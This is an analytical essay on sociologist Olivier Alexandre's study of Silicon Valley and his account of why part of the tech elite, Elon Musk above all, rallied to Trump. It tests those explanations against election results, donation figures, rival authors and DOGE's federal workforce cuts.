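# Olivier Alexandre on the tech elite's political turn, Elon Musk and Trump

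## Who Olivier Alexandre is and how he studies Silicon Valley

Olivier Alexandre is a French sociologist who has studied Silicon Valley, the technology district around San Francisco Bay, since 2015. He is a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and deputy director of its Centre for Internet and Society. For most of that time, the Valley's technology industry leaned Democratic. In 2024 and 2025, part of the tech elite (the founders, chief executives and large investors of the US technology industry, as distinct from its employees) switched its support to Donald Trump. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, went furthest. He campaigned for Trump and then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which he cut federal staff and spending in 2025.

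Alexandre, a sociologist who wrote a long book on Silicon Valley, was an obvious person for French journalists to ask about the tech elite's political turn. He calls it a "ralliement", or rallying. In Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025), he attributed it largely to friction with the Democrats and harder times for tech companies. His credibility on this subject depends partly on how he came to know the Valley.

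### From Netflix to the whole Valley

Olivier Alexandre began as a sociologist of culture, with a dissertation on French cinema. When Netflix arrived in France in 2014, it alarmed the film people he had been studying, who had dealt with Hollywood for a century but not with a company from northern California. He decided to study the company during his postdoctoral years. Fred Turner, a Stanford professor who has written on Silicon Valley's ties to the 1960s counterculture, helped him get a visiting post there.

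In University of California Press' *Q&A with Olivier Alexandre, author of "Tech"* (2025), Alexandre describes cycling to the Netflix campus in Los Gatos and finding no fences, walls or guards. The company had put its famous memo on corporate culture online, and its engineers published technical articles that anyone could read. But employees would not talk to him without the approval of the public relations team. In an interview about *Tech* for the book site Rorotoko, he calls this the "tech transparency paradox": the industry looks open, and is open to people with something to bet, sell or buy, but he had none of these. In the slides of a talk he gave in December 2025, *On y voit (presque) rien* (2025), or "You can see (almost) nothing", he sums up the companies' defences as silence, public relations and non-disclosure agreements.

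He did notice a gap in the research through this failure. Historians, geographers and journalists had written about Silicon Valley, but he could find no sociological study of it as a whole, so he set out to write one.

According to CNRS News' *Silicon Valley, a sociologist in the tech kingdom* (2023), Alexandre spent seven years on the study, two of them on site, and carried out more than 2,000 observations and nearly 150 interviews. He tried to match his interviewees to the make-up of the local population and its organisations. He spent his days writing to strangers from his computer, but fewer than one in ten replied, and only half of those replies led to an interview. In the evenings he went to meet-ups and to contests where founders present a project in a few minutes. According to the slides, he interviewed entrepreneurs, programmers, designers and investors, but also civil servants,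 lawyers, artists, activists and journalists. He also attended trade shows, city hall hearings and Burning Man, the desert festival that draws a quarter of its crowd from the Valley, and assembled data on 15,000 companies from Crunchbase (a database of start-ups and their funding), Twitter and LinkedIn.

The French book counts 147 in-depth interviews. *Tech*, a long and admiring review of it on the blog Startup-Book (2023), dates most of them to around 2016. By late 2025 Alexandre was speaking of "more than 150", so he can have added only a few while the tech elite was rallying to Trump. His fieldwork describes the Valley before that political turn, which makes it a good baseline but a poor source on the turn itself.

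Two books came out of the study. Seuil published *La Tech. Quand la Silicon Valley refait le monde* in March 2023, at 560 pages. The University of California Press brought out a shorter English version, *Tech* (2025), in September 2025, with three parts called "Space", "Work" and "Spirit" and a conclusion titled "Tech's Political Future". In the Rorotoko interview Alexandre invites readers to compare the tone of the introduction with that of the conclusion. When he started, very few people in tech supported Trump; since he finished, he notes, many of its leaders have. (He says he finished in 2025, "right before" Trump's second election, which in fact took place in November 2024.)

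### "The star is the system"

Alexandre's main claim in the book is that the star of the industry is the system founders and companies work in, rather than any one of them. He uses "system" to mean the people, capital, infrastructure and data, along with the habits that hold them together.

Two thirds of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born abroad, according to figures Alexandre takes from the 2025 Silicon Valley Index. Many arrive young, far from family and the politics of home, and have little to do but work. Few people there know them or can judge them, so the Valley relies on what people there call the introduction. If A wants to meet C, A asks B, who knows both and vouches for A. A then owes B a favour, and perhaps C does too. These introductions determine who gets hired and who meets investors.

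Venture capitalists invest in young companies in exchange for shares, expecting most to fail and a few to make up for the losses. Alexandre speaks of a 90/10 regime, nine failures for every success, which he applies to projects inside the large companies as well as to start-ups. In his Crunchbase data for 2011 to 2021, the number of deals falls from 9,691 at the seed stage, where a company raises its first serious money, to 4,038 in the next main round (series A) and 661 in series D, three rounds later. Because nobody can tell in advance who will get through, people bet on individuals and stories, and founders learn to tell stories well.

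He calls the people who live this way "players". In *La tech*, a French reading note on the book, Deubel explains that the term stands for an ideal type of Valley worker who wants to use technology to change how the world is organised and keeps manoeuvring for a better position from which to do it.

On this view, the famous names matter less. According to CNRS News, Alexandre counts some 35,000 heads of companies behind the handful of stars, and roughly 15,000 firms, about half of them with fewer than ten employees. Yahoo went from a giant to a joke during his research, while Silicon Valley's organisation stayed the same. Applied to politics, the claim suggests looking first at what changed in the money, rules and competition that all these people faced, and only then at what Elon Musk was thinking.

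Everyone in the Valley lives in the same system, yet most of them did not rally to Trump. Alexandre himself told Le Monde that even among tech billionaires, more had backed the Democrat, Kamala Harris, than Trump. Shared pressure can explain why some people became restless, but to explain why only some of them turned to Trump, Alexandre also needs to look at individual differences, such as their careers, beliefs, business interests or grudges.

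### Four ways to get tech wrong

University of California Press also published Alexandre's list of four mistakes he tried to avoid. He wrote it for people who study the industry rather than elections, so the political applications below are inferences from it.

He calls one of them the mayfly syndrome, after the insects that fly at whatever is lit. The observer moves from one entrepreneur or product to the next and misses everything around them. Such an observer would date the tech elite's rallying to Trump from the latest donation or White House dinner, and would have to revise the explanation after every quarrel. Avoiding this requires following the subject over a long period, and Alexandre's ten years on it help him here.

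The entrepreneurial myth treats founders as heroes born with special powers (Alexandre mentions Hercules, Achilles and the Atlas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who made heroes of industrialists). He argues that despising founders is the same mistake as idolising them, because both attribute everything to the founder's character and ignore where his influence and resources come from. Much of the commentary on Musk makes this mistake. His temperament does little to explain why investors and executives who don't share it also rallied to Trump.

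Techno-moralism, judging technology as good or bad before describing it, is the one he handles least comfortably. He says he cannot argue people out of their sense of right and wrong, and that his job is to explain insiders' values to outsiders and point out where insiders' conduct departs from their claims. For a political shift, this means describing how the move looked to those who made it. That is useful but risky, because a sympathetic description can slide into accepting their excuses. He also does not always keep to his rule. In CNRS News he makes judgements, possibly fair ones, when he speaks of "unbridled capitalism" and of a self-declared meritocracy that works like an aristocracy built around Stanford.

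Alexandre uses the term "Disneyland effect" for the pull of Silicon Valley's spectacle of product demonstrations, parties, trials and daily controversies between celebrities. Visitors can enjoy or hate a theme park without learning how it works. He chose to be an observer rather than a visitor or an employee. The partnership of Trump and Musk was a spectacle of this kind, much of it on a social network that Musk owned. An analyst who followed it post by post could have reported a lot without explaining much.

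Alexandre expressed similar caution in an older article in the journal *Glocalism*. He borrows a warning from two earlier writers against both demonising technology and being blindly enthusiastic about it, so he did not develop this caution for the Trump years.

### What 150 interviews can and cannot show

Fieldwork of this kind is good for finding out what people value, how their careers run and whom they depend on. It can also clarify their politics. The 2023 book found that most people in the Valley were pragmatic progressives and liberals who mostly voted Democratic, and who liked the state as an investor while asking it for tax cuts. Outsiders often describe the Valley as libertarian, meaning that it puts individual freedom first and wants the state to do very little. But according to a note from the book quoted on the blog Startup-Book, the Libertarian Party had only 2,600 of San Francisco's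 468,000 registered voters in the early 2010s, or about half of one percent. Party registration is a crude measure, since plenty of people with libertarian instincts register as something else, but the figure makes it hard to argue that the Valley was full of committed libertarians.

Alexandre's research cannot show why a few billionaires did what they did. He describes himself as an outsider with no connections, in an industry where only high-profile journalists get close to the large companies. When he tells Le Monde that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon are opportunists, he is presumably inferring their motives from the timing of their moves and their public actions, as any newspaper reader could. His knowledge of the milieu makes this interpretation more plausible but does not make it a research finding. He also learned in the Valley not to take its stories at face value,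 and that caution applies to a founder's public account of his own political conversion.

Turner recommended the book highly, but he had helped bring Alexandre to Stanford, so the anthropologist Marc Abélès is a more independent judge. In *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest*, a review first published in May 2023, Abélès admires Alexandre's immersion and thinks the chapters on programmers are the best in the book. But he objects that Alexandre compares Silicon Valley with no other technology district and gives too little space to ideologies such as transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry human beings beyond their biological limits. He also argues that by building his analysis on the notion of the player, Alexandre stays inside the categories that local developers and investors use about themselves, so the preceding chapters give little support to his closing call to bring tech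 under political control.

Abélès wrote this a year before tech leaders rallied to Trump, and each complaint is more serious now. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the causes Alexandre names are specific to the Valley or would have moved rich investors anywhere. The thin treatment of ideology matters more now that some of the ideologues have influence with the president. A sociologist who uses the insiders' vocabulary may also adopt their grievances. Still, the book was not about Trump, and it would be odd to blame it for missing a shift that Alexandre said in March 2025 had been unthinkable only a year and a half earlier.

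### His texts on the political turn

His publications on the political turn are scattered and mostly short. Delépine (2025) interviewed him before Trump took office for *Olivier Alexandre, sociologue au CNRS et spécialiste de l'industrie du numérique*, which ran to four pages in the 1 February 2025 issue of the monthly *Alternatives économiques*. The headline quotes Alexandre as saying that Musk and tech want to shrink the public sphere to the benefit of the private one. The online daily AOC published him on 10 July 2024 and on 21 and 22 May 2025, according to its author page *Olivier Alexandre*. The two interviews about the English book, published on 2 September and 23 October 2025, touch on the subject only lightly, and the first focuses more on who gets to choose the future.

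The most recent text, *Les ruses de la raison numérique* (Alexandre, 2026), appeared on the site La Vie des idées on 11 March 2026. It reviews a book by Sébastien Broca on the critics of the digital industry and mentions the tech elite's rallying to Trump only in passing, but it shows how Alexandre thinks such things should be studied. Broca worked from a thousand documents, from court rulings to tweets. Alexandre respects the result but distrusts the method, arguing that reading history backwards from texts makes it look as though it could only have gone one way. He dislikes the label "big tech" for a related reason. It suggests a single, uniform group with lasting control over events, in an industry where Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo all fell. If he is right, we should not expect "big tech" to have moved to Trump as a bloc, or to stay with him as one.

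In the Le Monde interview of 25 March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, the newspaper asked Alexandre why figures from a historically Democratic industry had changed sides. He gave a list of causes, several of them specific enough to check.

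## Why part of the tech elite moved to Trump

Alexandre distinguishes several groups among the tech leaders who rallied to Trump. In Le Monde he places Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and David Sacks closest to the president. The three knew one another from the payments company PayPal. Thiel is an openly conservative investor, and Sacks went on to advise Trump on AI. Alexandre places Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among those who present themselves as patriots. He considers Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos opportunists making the best of the situation.

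The division is rough, but it matters because something that influenced an investor like Andreessen may not have influenced the head of Meta. Alexandre mostly doesn't say which cause influenced whom. He does say that most of Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley had previously criticised him, that some backed him late or under pressure, and that many wanted to stop Kamala Harris more than they wanted Trump.

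### Expensive money, expensive AI

Alexandre calls the economic factor decisive. Tech companies were going through a difficult period because interest rates had risen, AI required huge investments, and they faced Chinese competition and the prospect of new rules.

Higher interest rates hurt start-ups more than most businesses because their profits are so far in the future. An investor who can earn 1% a year on safe bonds should pay about $90 today for a promise of $100 in ten years. At 5%, the same promise is worth about $61. A young company that hopes to make its money in a decade therefore loses about a third of its value, even if its prospects haven't changed.

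Venture capitalists also need to get their money out, usually by selling a start-up's shares on the stock market or selling the whole company to a larger one. Mathews (2024), in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*, reported that interest rates began to climb in 2022, that stock market listings almost stopped, and that acquisitions slowed considerably. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist she interviewed, remembered plenty of cash under Trump and a shortage under Biden. He conceded that neither president necessarily deserved the credit or the blame, and he was planning to give money to Harris anyway. So an investor could feel the financial pressure Alexandre describes and keep supporting the Democrats.

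The journalist Jacob Silverman offers a reason why investors worried about high interest rates would think Trump could help. In his book *Gilded Rage*, he argues that a decade of near-zero rates made founders rich and grandiose. When it ended, in his account, they turned to government policy for what they could no longer get from the market, and Trump would sell them almost anything they wanted.

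The cost of AI explains the move less well. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would spend $670 billion on AI in 2026, or 2.1% of US economic output. A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever is in the White House. But this spending comes well after the election, so it better explains why the big companies stay close to Trump than why Andreessen endorsed him in July 2024.

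Alexandre mentions Chinese competition only in passing, and it is hard to see how it favoured Trump in particular. Officials under Biden also wanted the United States to dominate AI ahead of China, as the political scientist Henry Farrell points out. But the rivalry did give tech leaders a convenient argument. Compact's reviewer notes that they now tend to cite national security when asking for light regulation, saying that China will pull ahead if America restricts them.

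European regulation gave companies a more direct reason to want an ally in Washington. According to *Les nouveaux conseillers du prince* (El Hilali, 2025), American tech companies count on the president to intervene when foreign governments plan strict laws on data or competition.

### Antitrust and three feared plans

Biden chose Lina Khan, a critic of the large platforms, to head the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Alexandre lists her appointment as a sign that the Democrats had taken a harder line on tech. The French foreign policy institute Ifri (2025) goes further, arguing that the main tech billionaires rallied to Trump in reaction to Biden's antitrust campaign.

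Khan also gave venture capitalists a reason to dislike her, though a less direct one than Zuckerberg's. Large companies are important buyers of start-ups, so a regulator who blocks these purchases also keeps investors from cashing in. According to Mathews, Khan challenged several expensive deals, including Adobe's $20 billion purchase of the design start-up Figma, which Adobe abandoned. Microsoft bought the game maker Activision Blizzard for $69 billion, but it had to fight the government first.

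There are two problems with treating antitrust as the main cause. Trump had talked of breaking up the big tech companies, as Walker (2026) recalls in a review of Silverman's book, so he was a risky choice for anyone who feared a break-up. Ifri also dates the libertarians' first move towards Trump to his tax cut of December 2017 and the deregulation around it, more than three years before Biden took office. Antitrust may still have given tech leaders a reason to back Trump, but only those who thought he would bargain where Khan would not.

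Alexandre also names three Biden plans that investors such as Andreessen and Sacks saw as a threat: social and environmental standards for venture capital, a tax on unrealised gains, and a strict framework for cryptocurrencies.

An unrealised gain is the rise in value of something you still own. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company that investors value at $100 million, so her stake is worth $20 million on paper. A year later the company is worth $1 billion and her stake $200 million. She has sold nothing and lives on a salary of $200,000. If the law taxes gains only when people sell, she owes nothing yet. A 25% tax on unrealised gains would cost her $45 million that year. To pay it, she would have to sell almost a quarter of her shares and give up some control of her company. She might not find a buyer, because the shares trade on no exchange. If the company's value then fell back to $100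 million, she would have paid $45 million in tax on a gain she no longer had.

These numbers are only an illustration, since Alexandre gives no details of the plan. Lawmakers could spare her most of this by letting owners of unlisted shares pay the tax when they sell. They have a reason to want the tax, because very rich people can borrow against their shares for decades without selling them. But investors whose business is owning shares in young companies were bound to hate the idea.

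The crypto plan threatened fewer people, but some of them had a lot to lose. Andreessen Horowitz had more than 150 crypto-related companies in its portfolio, according to Markoff and Siegel's *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage*. Many in the crypto business already blamed the state of their industry on Gary Gensler, Biden's choice to run the financial markets regulator.

Alexandre doesn't say what the social and environmental standards would have required. In a manifesto published in October 2023, Andreessen attacked "sustainability" and "social responsibility", which he described as part of a campaign against technology and life.

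All three plans affect venture capitalists far more than they affect Meta or Amazon. Alexandre adds that these investors found a representative in J. D. Vance, Trump's running mate, who had worked briefly in venture capital. The other reasons Alexandre lists are Musk's quarrels with Democrats and the attempts by the federal government and California to regulate AI.

### A reactionary minority

Alexandre also told Le Monde that Silicon Valley has a small but influential line of reactionary conservatives that goes back to the origins of Stanford University. He called Thiel, Sacks and Musk its distant heirs. They believe that affirmative action and attention to minorities may drag the country into decline and rule by the mediocre. They would rather favour the best minds and entrepreneurs, who often turn out to be white men with engineering degrees.

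He distinguishes this from libertarianism, which covers a wide range of opinions. Libertarianism attracts people in the Valley through the idea that the company is the basic unit of politics, and that outside bodies such as states, unions and small shareholders should have as little influence as possible. A person can hold that view without opposing affirmative action.

The Stanford lineage is the least convincing part of Alexandre's explanation. Mathews reports that Sacks and Andreessen supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, while Thiel spoke at the Republican convention. If Sacks was an heir to the reactionary tradition, that didn't stop him from backing Clinton against Trump then, so something else must have changed by 2024.

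### How small a minority?

When Le Monde asked whether most of Silicon Valley had shifted to the Republicans, Alexandre said no. He said Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2024 and did not exceed 25% in the Valley's three counties. The shares below are based on two California Secretary of State documents. Those for 2016 come directly from *Statewide Summary by County for President*, and those for 2024 are calculated from the vote counts in *Counties by Board of Equalization Districts for President*.

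| County | Trump 2016 | Trump 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| San Mateo | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| Santa Clara | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| All three together | about 17% | 23.6% |

He is right about San Francisco. His 25% ceiling holds for the three counties combined, but not for Santa Clara, which is the largest of the three and home to Apple, Google and Nvidia. The error is small and doesn't undermine his point, since Harris won 68% of the vote in Santa Clara.

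Markoff and Siegel call the Valley's move to the right a mirage, while Price argues the opposite in *Silicon Valley's swing toward Trump is real*. They mostly measure different things. The Valley is still heavily Democratic, but it did swing toward Trump. That swing had little to do with tech. Price's provisional figures show the Democratic share falling 4.5 points in Santa Clara between 2020 and 2024, and 4.6 points in California as a whole. CalMatters found that Harris did worse than Biden in all but one of the state's 58 counties, most of which have little or no technology industry.

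Much of the swing since 2020 also came from a fall in Democratic votes. Trump received 214,612 votes in Santa Clara in 2020, according to City-Stats' *Santa Clara County, CA*, and 210,924 in 2024. His share rose because the Democrats lost about 107,000 votes there. Rogue Valley Times' *In Kamala Harris’ home county, 1 in 5 Biden voters disappeared* (2024) counted 389,000 lost Democratic votes across five Bay Area counties. Trump did gain votes over the longer period that Alexandre uses, including about 66,000 in Santa Clara since 2016.

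County results are a poor guide to the tech elite because they include all voters. Markoff and Siegel use a closer proxy, seven of the Valley's richest towns, where Harris beat Trump by 76.2% to 20.1%. Trump's share there was lower than in either San Mateo or Santa Clara County. He did somewhat better in Atherton, often called the wealthiest town in the country, but still lost by 71% to 27%. These results are good evidence against a general move to Trump among wealthy tech people, though they don't show how a few dozen billionaires behaved.

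Alexandre claims that most of the billionaires who took sides chose Harris, but he cites no count. He adds that Trump's supporters were louder and spent more. Mathews names prominent people on both sides, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former Meta executive Sheryl Sandberg for Harris, but we can't tell from a list of names which side had more. Some people are also hard to assign to one side. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, announced his support for Trump and also gave money to the Harris campaign, according to Price.

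Alexandre's claim that employees of Netflix, Google and Apple still gave overwhelmingly to Democrats is plausible but also hard to confirm. The best comparison is from 2016, when, according to Compact, tech employees gave Clinton $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. The anthropologist Roberto González writes in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* that seven in ten of the region's tech workers did not vote for Trump. That looks like the figure for all voters in the area, in which case it probably understates how Democratic the tech workers are.

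Alexandre is probably right that few people moved to Trump, but those who did controlled a lot of the money. The New Republic reports that 98% of the tech industry's donations went to Democrats in 2020. By late 2025, the nonprofit Public Citizen found that almost three quarters of the industry's political spending was going to Republicans. Nearly half of all the spending came from Musk alone, and the rest was split roughly evenly between the parties. The 2020 and 2025 figures may not measure quite the same thing, but even without Musk, the fall in the Democratic share from 98% to about half is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

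### Enemies, ancestors and employees

Several writers who agree on most of these facts explain them differently. Farrell, in an interview for the magazine Le Grand Continent, starts with the dislike that tech leaders and Trump's movement shared for what the Biden administration was doing, whatever they thought of each other. He also cites wounded pride. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that the White House brushed them off with second-level officials, which hurt in an industry whose leaders the American press had nearly worshipped until about 2015.

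Farrell also draws on research by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, which found that tech founders were fairly left-wing on social questions and even open to some redistribution, but fiercely hostile to anyone telling them how to run their companies. He reads their anger at "woke" politics as part of this hostility, since they objected to other people having a say in the workplace, not to how people lived. This is close to Alexandre's view of the company as the basic unit of politics, and it helps explain how people with liberal views on most subjects could end up supporting Trump.

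Farrell puts more weight on fear and self-interest in explaining the period after the election. Trump rewards friends and punishes enemies more readily than earlier presidents did, so a chief executive who stays away may lose a deal to a competitor. This explanation fits Alexandre's opportunists well. El Hilali recounts that Bezos stopped the Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Harris. After Trump won, Bezos announced that the paper would no longer run opinion pieces opposing personal liberties and free markets.

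González and others trace the move to Trump much further back. González describes a right-wing tradition in the Valley that includes George Gilder, an investment guru who celebrated entrepreneurs and traditional gender roles in the 1990s, and Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Gil Durán argues in *The Nerd Reich*, which Compact also reviews, that the embrace of Trump simply reveals the industry's true character.

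These writers are right that the ideas were there, and Abélès had already complained that Alexandre gave ideology too little room. But ideas dating from the 1990s can't by themselves explain a change in 2024. Compact cites a 2017 survey of 600 members of the tech elite in which only 8% had voted for Trump. Its reviewer also notes that Thiel, whom Durán presents as the power behind the throne, kept out of the 2024 campaign. González concedes that most of the tech elite acted out of opportunism and fear. The tradition probably explains Thiel's position, and it may have given the others a vocabulary once they had decided to move.

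Tan and Redwine focus on employees in *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026). Both have organised tech workers, and Redwine helped create the union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter. They argue that in the 2010s companies recruited young progressives by promising to improve the world, and engineers were so scarce that bosses had to keep them happy. From 2017 these employees began to hold their companies to the promise. Google's staff made the company give up work on military weapons. According to Guillaud's account of the book in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie* (2026), Twitter's staff played a decisive part in the company's decision to ban Trump in January 2021, against the wishes of its chief executive.

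Then interest rates rose in 2022, and bosses no longer had to be so generous. Musk bought Twitter and fired 80% of its staff, which showed other executives what they could get away with. Tan tells Blanc in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that many employers moved right because of their own employees' unrest, which they blamed on progressive politics. Schneider had already made a similar case in *Tech’s Turn to Trump was a Labor Story*.

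Their best evidence is Andreessen's account. He told the New York Times that his old understanding with the Democrats broke down because of "the kids", graduates of elite universities who by 2013 believed that capitalism and tech were evil. But he dates his final decision to a White House meeting about regulating AI in May 2024, so his account also supports Alexandre's explanation.

The timing of events weakens Tan and Redwine's argument. If the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 had already broken the workers' power, tech bosses had little need for Trump to do it in 2024, the year in which Redwine thinks organising may have reached its lowest point. They also write that the bosses began to fall in line with Trump soon after he first took office, and that the protests came in response, which makes it harder to blame the protests for the bosses' politics. A weaker version of their argument is more convincing.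 By 2024, an executive could endorse Trump without much fear of the staff walkout he would have risked in 2018.

### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing people who faced the same pressures but chose differently is a better way to separate the causes than comparing dates, because the rise in rates, Khan's term and the layoffs all fall between 2021 and 2024. Mathews reports that at Sequoia Capital, one of the largest venture capital firms, partners Shaun Maguire and Doug Leone supported Trump, while Michael Moritz was a longtime Democratic donor. Interest rates, Khan and the tax on unrealised gains threatened them all in much the same way, so something more personal must have made the difference.

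A researcher with enough cases could properly test these explanations. If money and regulation drove the move to Trump, the investors with the most crypto and the most unsold start-ups should have moved first and given most. If conflict with employees drove it, the bosses who faced the most protests should have moved furthest. Google doesn't fit the second prediction well, because its staff were among the most rebellious but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was not among Trump's prominent backers during the campaign. The labour explanation also fits venture capitalists, who employ few people themselves, less well than it fits the heads of large companies.

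Private messages from before the endorsements would be even better evidence. Nearly everything we know about these men's motives comes from interviews, podcasts and posts in which they explained themselves to an audience, and Andreessen had already organized his reasons into a tidy account by the time he talked to the New York Times.

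## Elon Musk's political role and the strains in the alliance

Alexandre attributes most of the tech elite's move to Trump to money and regulation, but Musk's partly to personal slights. He told Le Monde that Musk quarrelled with Californian Democrats in 2020 and did not receive an invitation from Joe Biden in 2021. Both happened, though press reports from the time complicate the story of the quarrel.

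### Two quarrels with Democrats

In the spring of 2020, Alameda County's Covid rules kept Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, closed. According to Alexandre, Musk wanted to reopen it, an elected Democrat swore at him on Twitter (now X), and Musk replied "message received".

The Democrat was Lorena Gonzalez, a state assembly member and former union organiser. According to Times of San Diego (2020), she was reacting to Musk's threat to move Tesla out of California. She added that the state had heavily subsidised a company that disregarded its workers' safety and fought unions. Alexandre leaves out the threat, which makes the insult look less provoked than it was.

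He also leaves out how friendly some Democrats were. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk* (2020) reports that Tesla sued the county and that Musk then defied it by restarting production, asking that he be the only one arrested if the police arrested anyone. But Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, had already let manufacturers in parts of the state reopen. Newsom praised Tesla and expected the Fremont plant to open within a week or so, and Musk thanked him.

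Trump went further, demanding on Twitter that California let Musk open the plant "NOW" (Bloomberg, *Musk thanks Trump for backing Tesla's California county defiance*, 2020). Musk thanked him too, and his brother Kimbal, a Tesla director, wrote that only California and Newsom could make him a Trump fan. So Musk knew four years before the 2024 campaign that Trump would take his side against a regulator.

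In August 2021 Biden held an electric-vehicle event at the White House with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, but not Tesla, which makes only electric cars. CleanTechnica (2021) reported that Biden's press secretary, when asked why, said the guests were the three largest employers of the United Auto Workers. Tesla's workers had no union. Musk complained that the administration was "controlled by the unions", according to Fortune (2022), and he was still complaining in January 2022 about Biden's neglect of Tesla.

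Kamala Harris now calls leaving Musk out a "big mistake". Ma (2025), in *Kamala Harris*, quotes her as assuming that it hit him hard and affected his outlook. She says she doesn't know him, so this is a guess, but Alexandre makes the same guess, and Harris has no reason to excuse Musk.

These slights help explain why Musk disliked the Democrats. They don't explain why he waited until 2024 to spend a fortune against them.

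### $288 million and a social network

Alexandre, citing the Washington Post, put Musk's campaign spending at more than $250 million, which was right but slightly out of date. In *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows*, the Post's reporters Thadani, Morse and Reston count at least $288 million for Trump and other Republican candidates, which made Musk the biggest donor of the election. They write that he had only dabbled in politics until that year.

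Much of the effort went through America PAC, a political committee Musk helped found. It sent canvassers to the closest states to find people who might support Trump but often didn't vote. Campaigns and outside groups normally face limits on working together, but a Federal Election Commission ruling in March 2024 had relaxed some of the rules, so America PAC could coordinate its canvassing with Trump's staff. Musk also spent at least $52.7 million on payments linked to a petition for free speech and the right to bear arms. Registered voters in seven states could earn $47 for each voter they referred, and Musk offered a daily prize of $1 million to people who signed. Democrats questioned whether this was legal, because federal law forbids paying people to register to vote.

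Alexandre contrasts Musk with Bill Gates, who reportedly gave $50 million to support Harris. Seipel and Gerut (2024), in *Bill Gates quietly donated $50 million to back Kamala Harris*, trace the figure to people close to Gates who spoke to the New York Times. Gates neither confirmed nor denied it. The money reportedly went to a nonprofit that supported Harris, while Musk's total includes help for other Republicans, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. Still, Musk spent almost six times as much and publicized it, which supports Alexandre's remark that Trump's backers in tech were fewer but louder.

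Musk also had X, which he had bought for $44 billion. Its effect on votes, if any, is hard to measure, but its influence on politicians was easier to see. In December 2024, before Trump took office, Musk campaigned on X against a spending bill and brought the federal government close to a shutdown. When the bill failed, he declared that the voice of the people had triumphed. Farrell argues in *Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors* that the voice was Musk's own, amplified by his platform.

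### The company as the basic unit of politics

Alexandre doesn't spell out why people in Silicon Valley are drawn to the idea of the company as the basic political unit. Presumably they reason that a founder builds a company and decides where it should go, and anyone who dislikes the decision can work, invest or shop elsewhere. On this view, outside bodies get in the way because they can overrule the founder: a state can close his factory, a union can call a strike, and small shareholders can vote against him or sue.

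In two of his quarrels with Democrats, Musk objected to other people's power over his business, or over its standing, more than to anything particularly left-wing. In 2020 a county health department told him when he could build cars. In 2021 he thought a union had decided which carmakers the president would honour.

Musk has never wanted the state to disappear. *Tech*, the blog review of Alexandre's 2023 book, names him among the Silicon Valley figures who like the state as an investor. Because his companies hold government contracts, he can't treat them as self-sufficient political units, even if he resents government inspectors.

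Wanting the government to leave companies alone also doesn't by itself explain Musk's role in DOGE, since someone who wanted only that would have no reason to run part of the government. Musk also had to believe that company heads govern better than officials do. In *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, Cuenca and Caro attribute a similar belief to him, describing his ideal as a society ruled by an elite of tech entrepreneurs.

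Before DOGE started work, Alexandre said that Musk wanted to shrink the public sphere to benefit the private one. Musk soon said much the same, telling a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2025 that the government should privatise "everything we possibly can", according to the opinion piece *Elon Musk’s Goal Isn’t Efficiency — It’s a Liquidation Sale*. The French journal Contretemps describes the aim differently, as making public authority subordinate to the big tech companies. The difference matters because a company with enough influence over a large state can profit from it, and a contractor like SpaceX might well prefer that to a small state.

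### What DOGE cut

DOGE helped to shrink the federal workforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, collected figures from 22 large agencies for its report *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Nearly 378,000 people left these agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joined. By January 2026 their combined staff had fallen by nearly 256,000, or more than 11%, in just over a year.

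DeSilver (2026), in *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office*, uses a different dataset and finds that the workforce shrank by 10.3%. His figures by agency show that the cuts were uneven.

| Agency | December 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for International Development (foreign aid) | 4,895 | 370 | -92.4% |
| Department of Education | 4,273 | 2,453 | -42.6% |
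| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1,752 | 1,248 | -28.8% |
| Treasury (including tax collection) | 117,063 | 89,881 | -23.2% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 4,866 | 3,992 | -18.0% |
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 227,584 | -1.6% |

Not all of this was Musk's doing. People leave the government every year, and about 193,000 did so in 2024. DeSilver's figures also show that hiring, which Trump's own orders restricted, fell by more than half. Agencies gained a net 71,000 people in 2024 and lost a net 231,000 in 2025, and roughly half of that reversal came from the drop in hiring.

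Musk's clearest contribution was the "fork in the road", an offer that let federal employees resign and stay on the payroll until the end of September. Axios' *Charted* (2026) reports that 162,000 people left the federal payroll in October 2025, most of them because they had accepted the offer. Musk had left the government months earlier. The government spent $6.7 billion in 2025 on paid leave for departing workers, according to Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work*.

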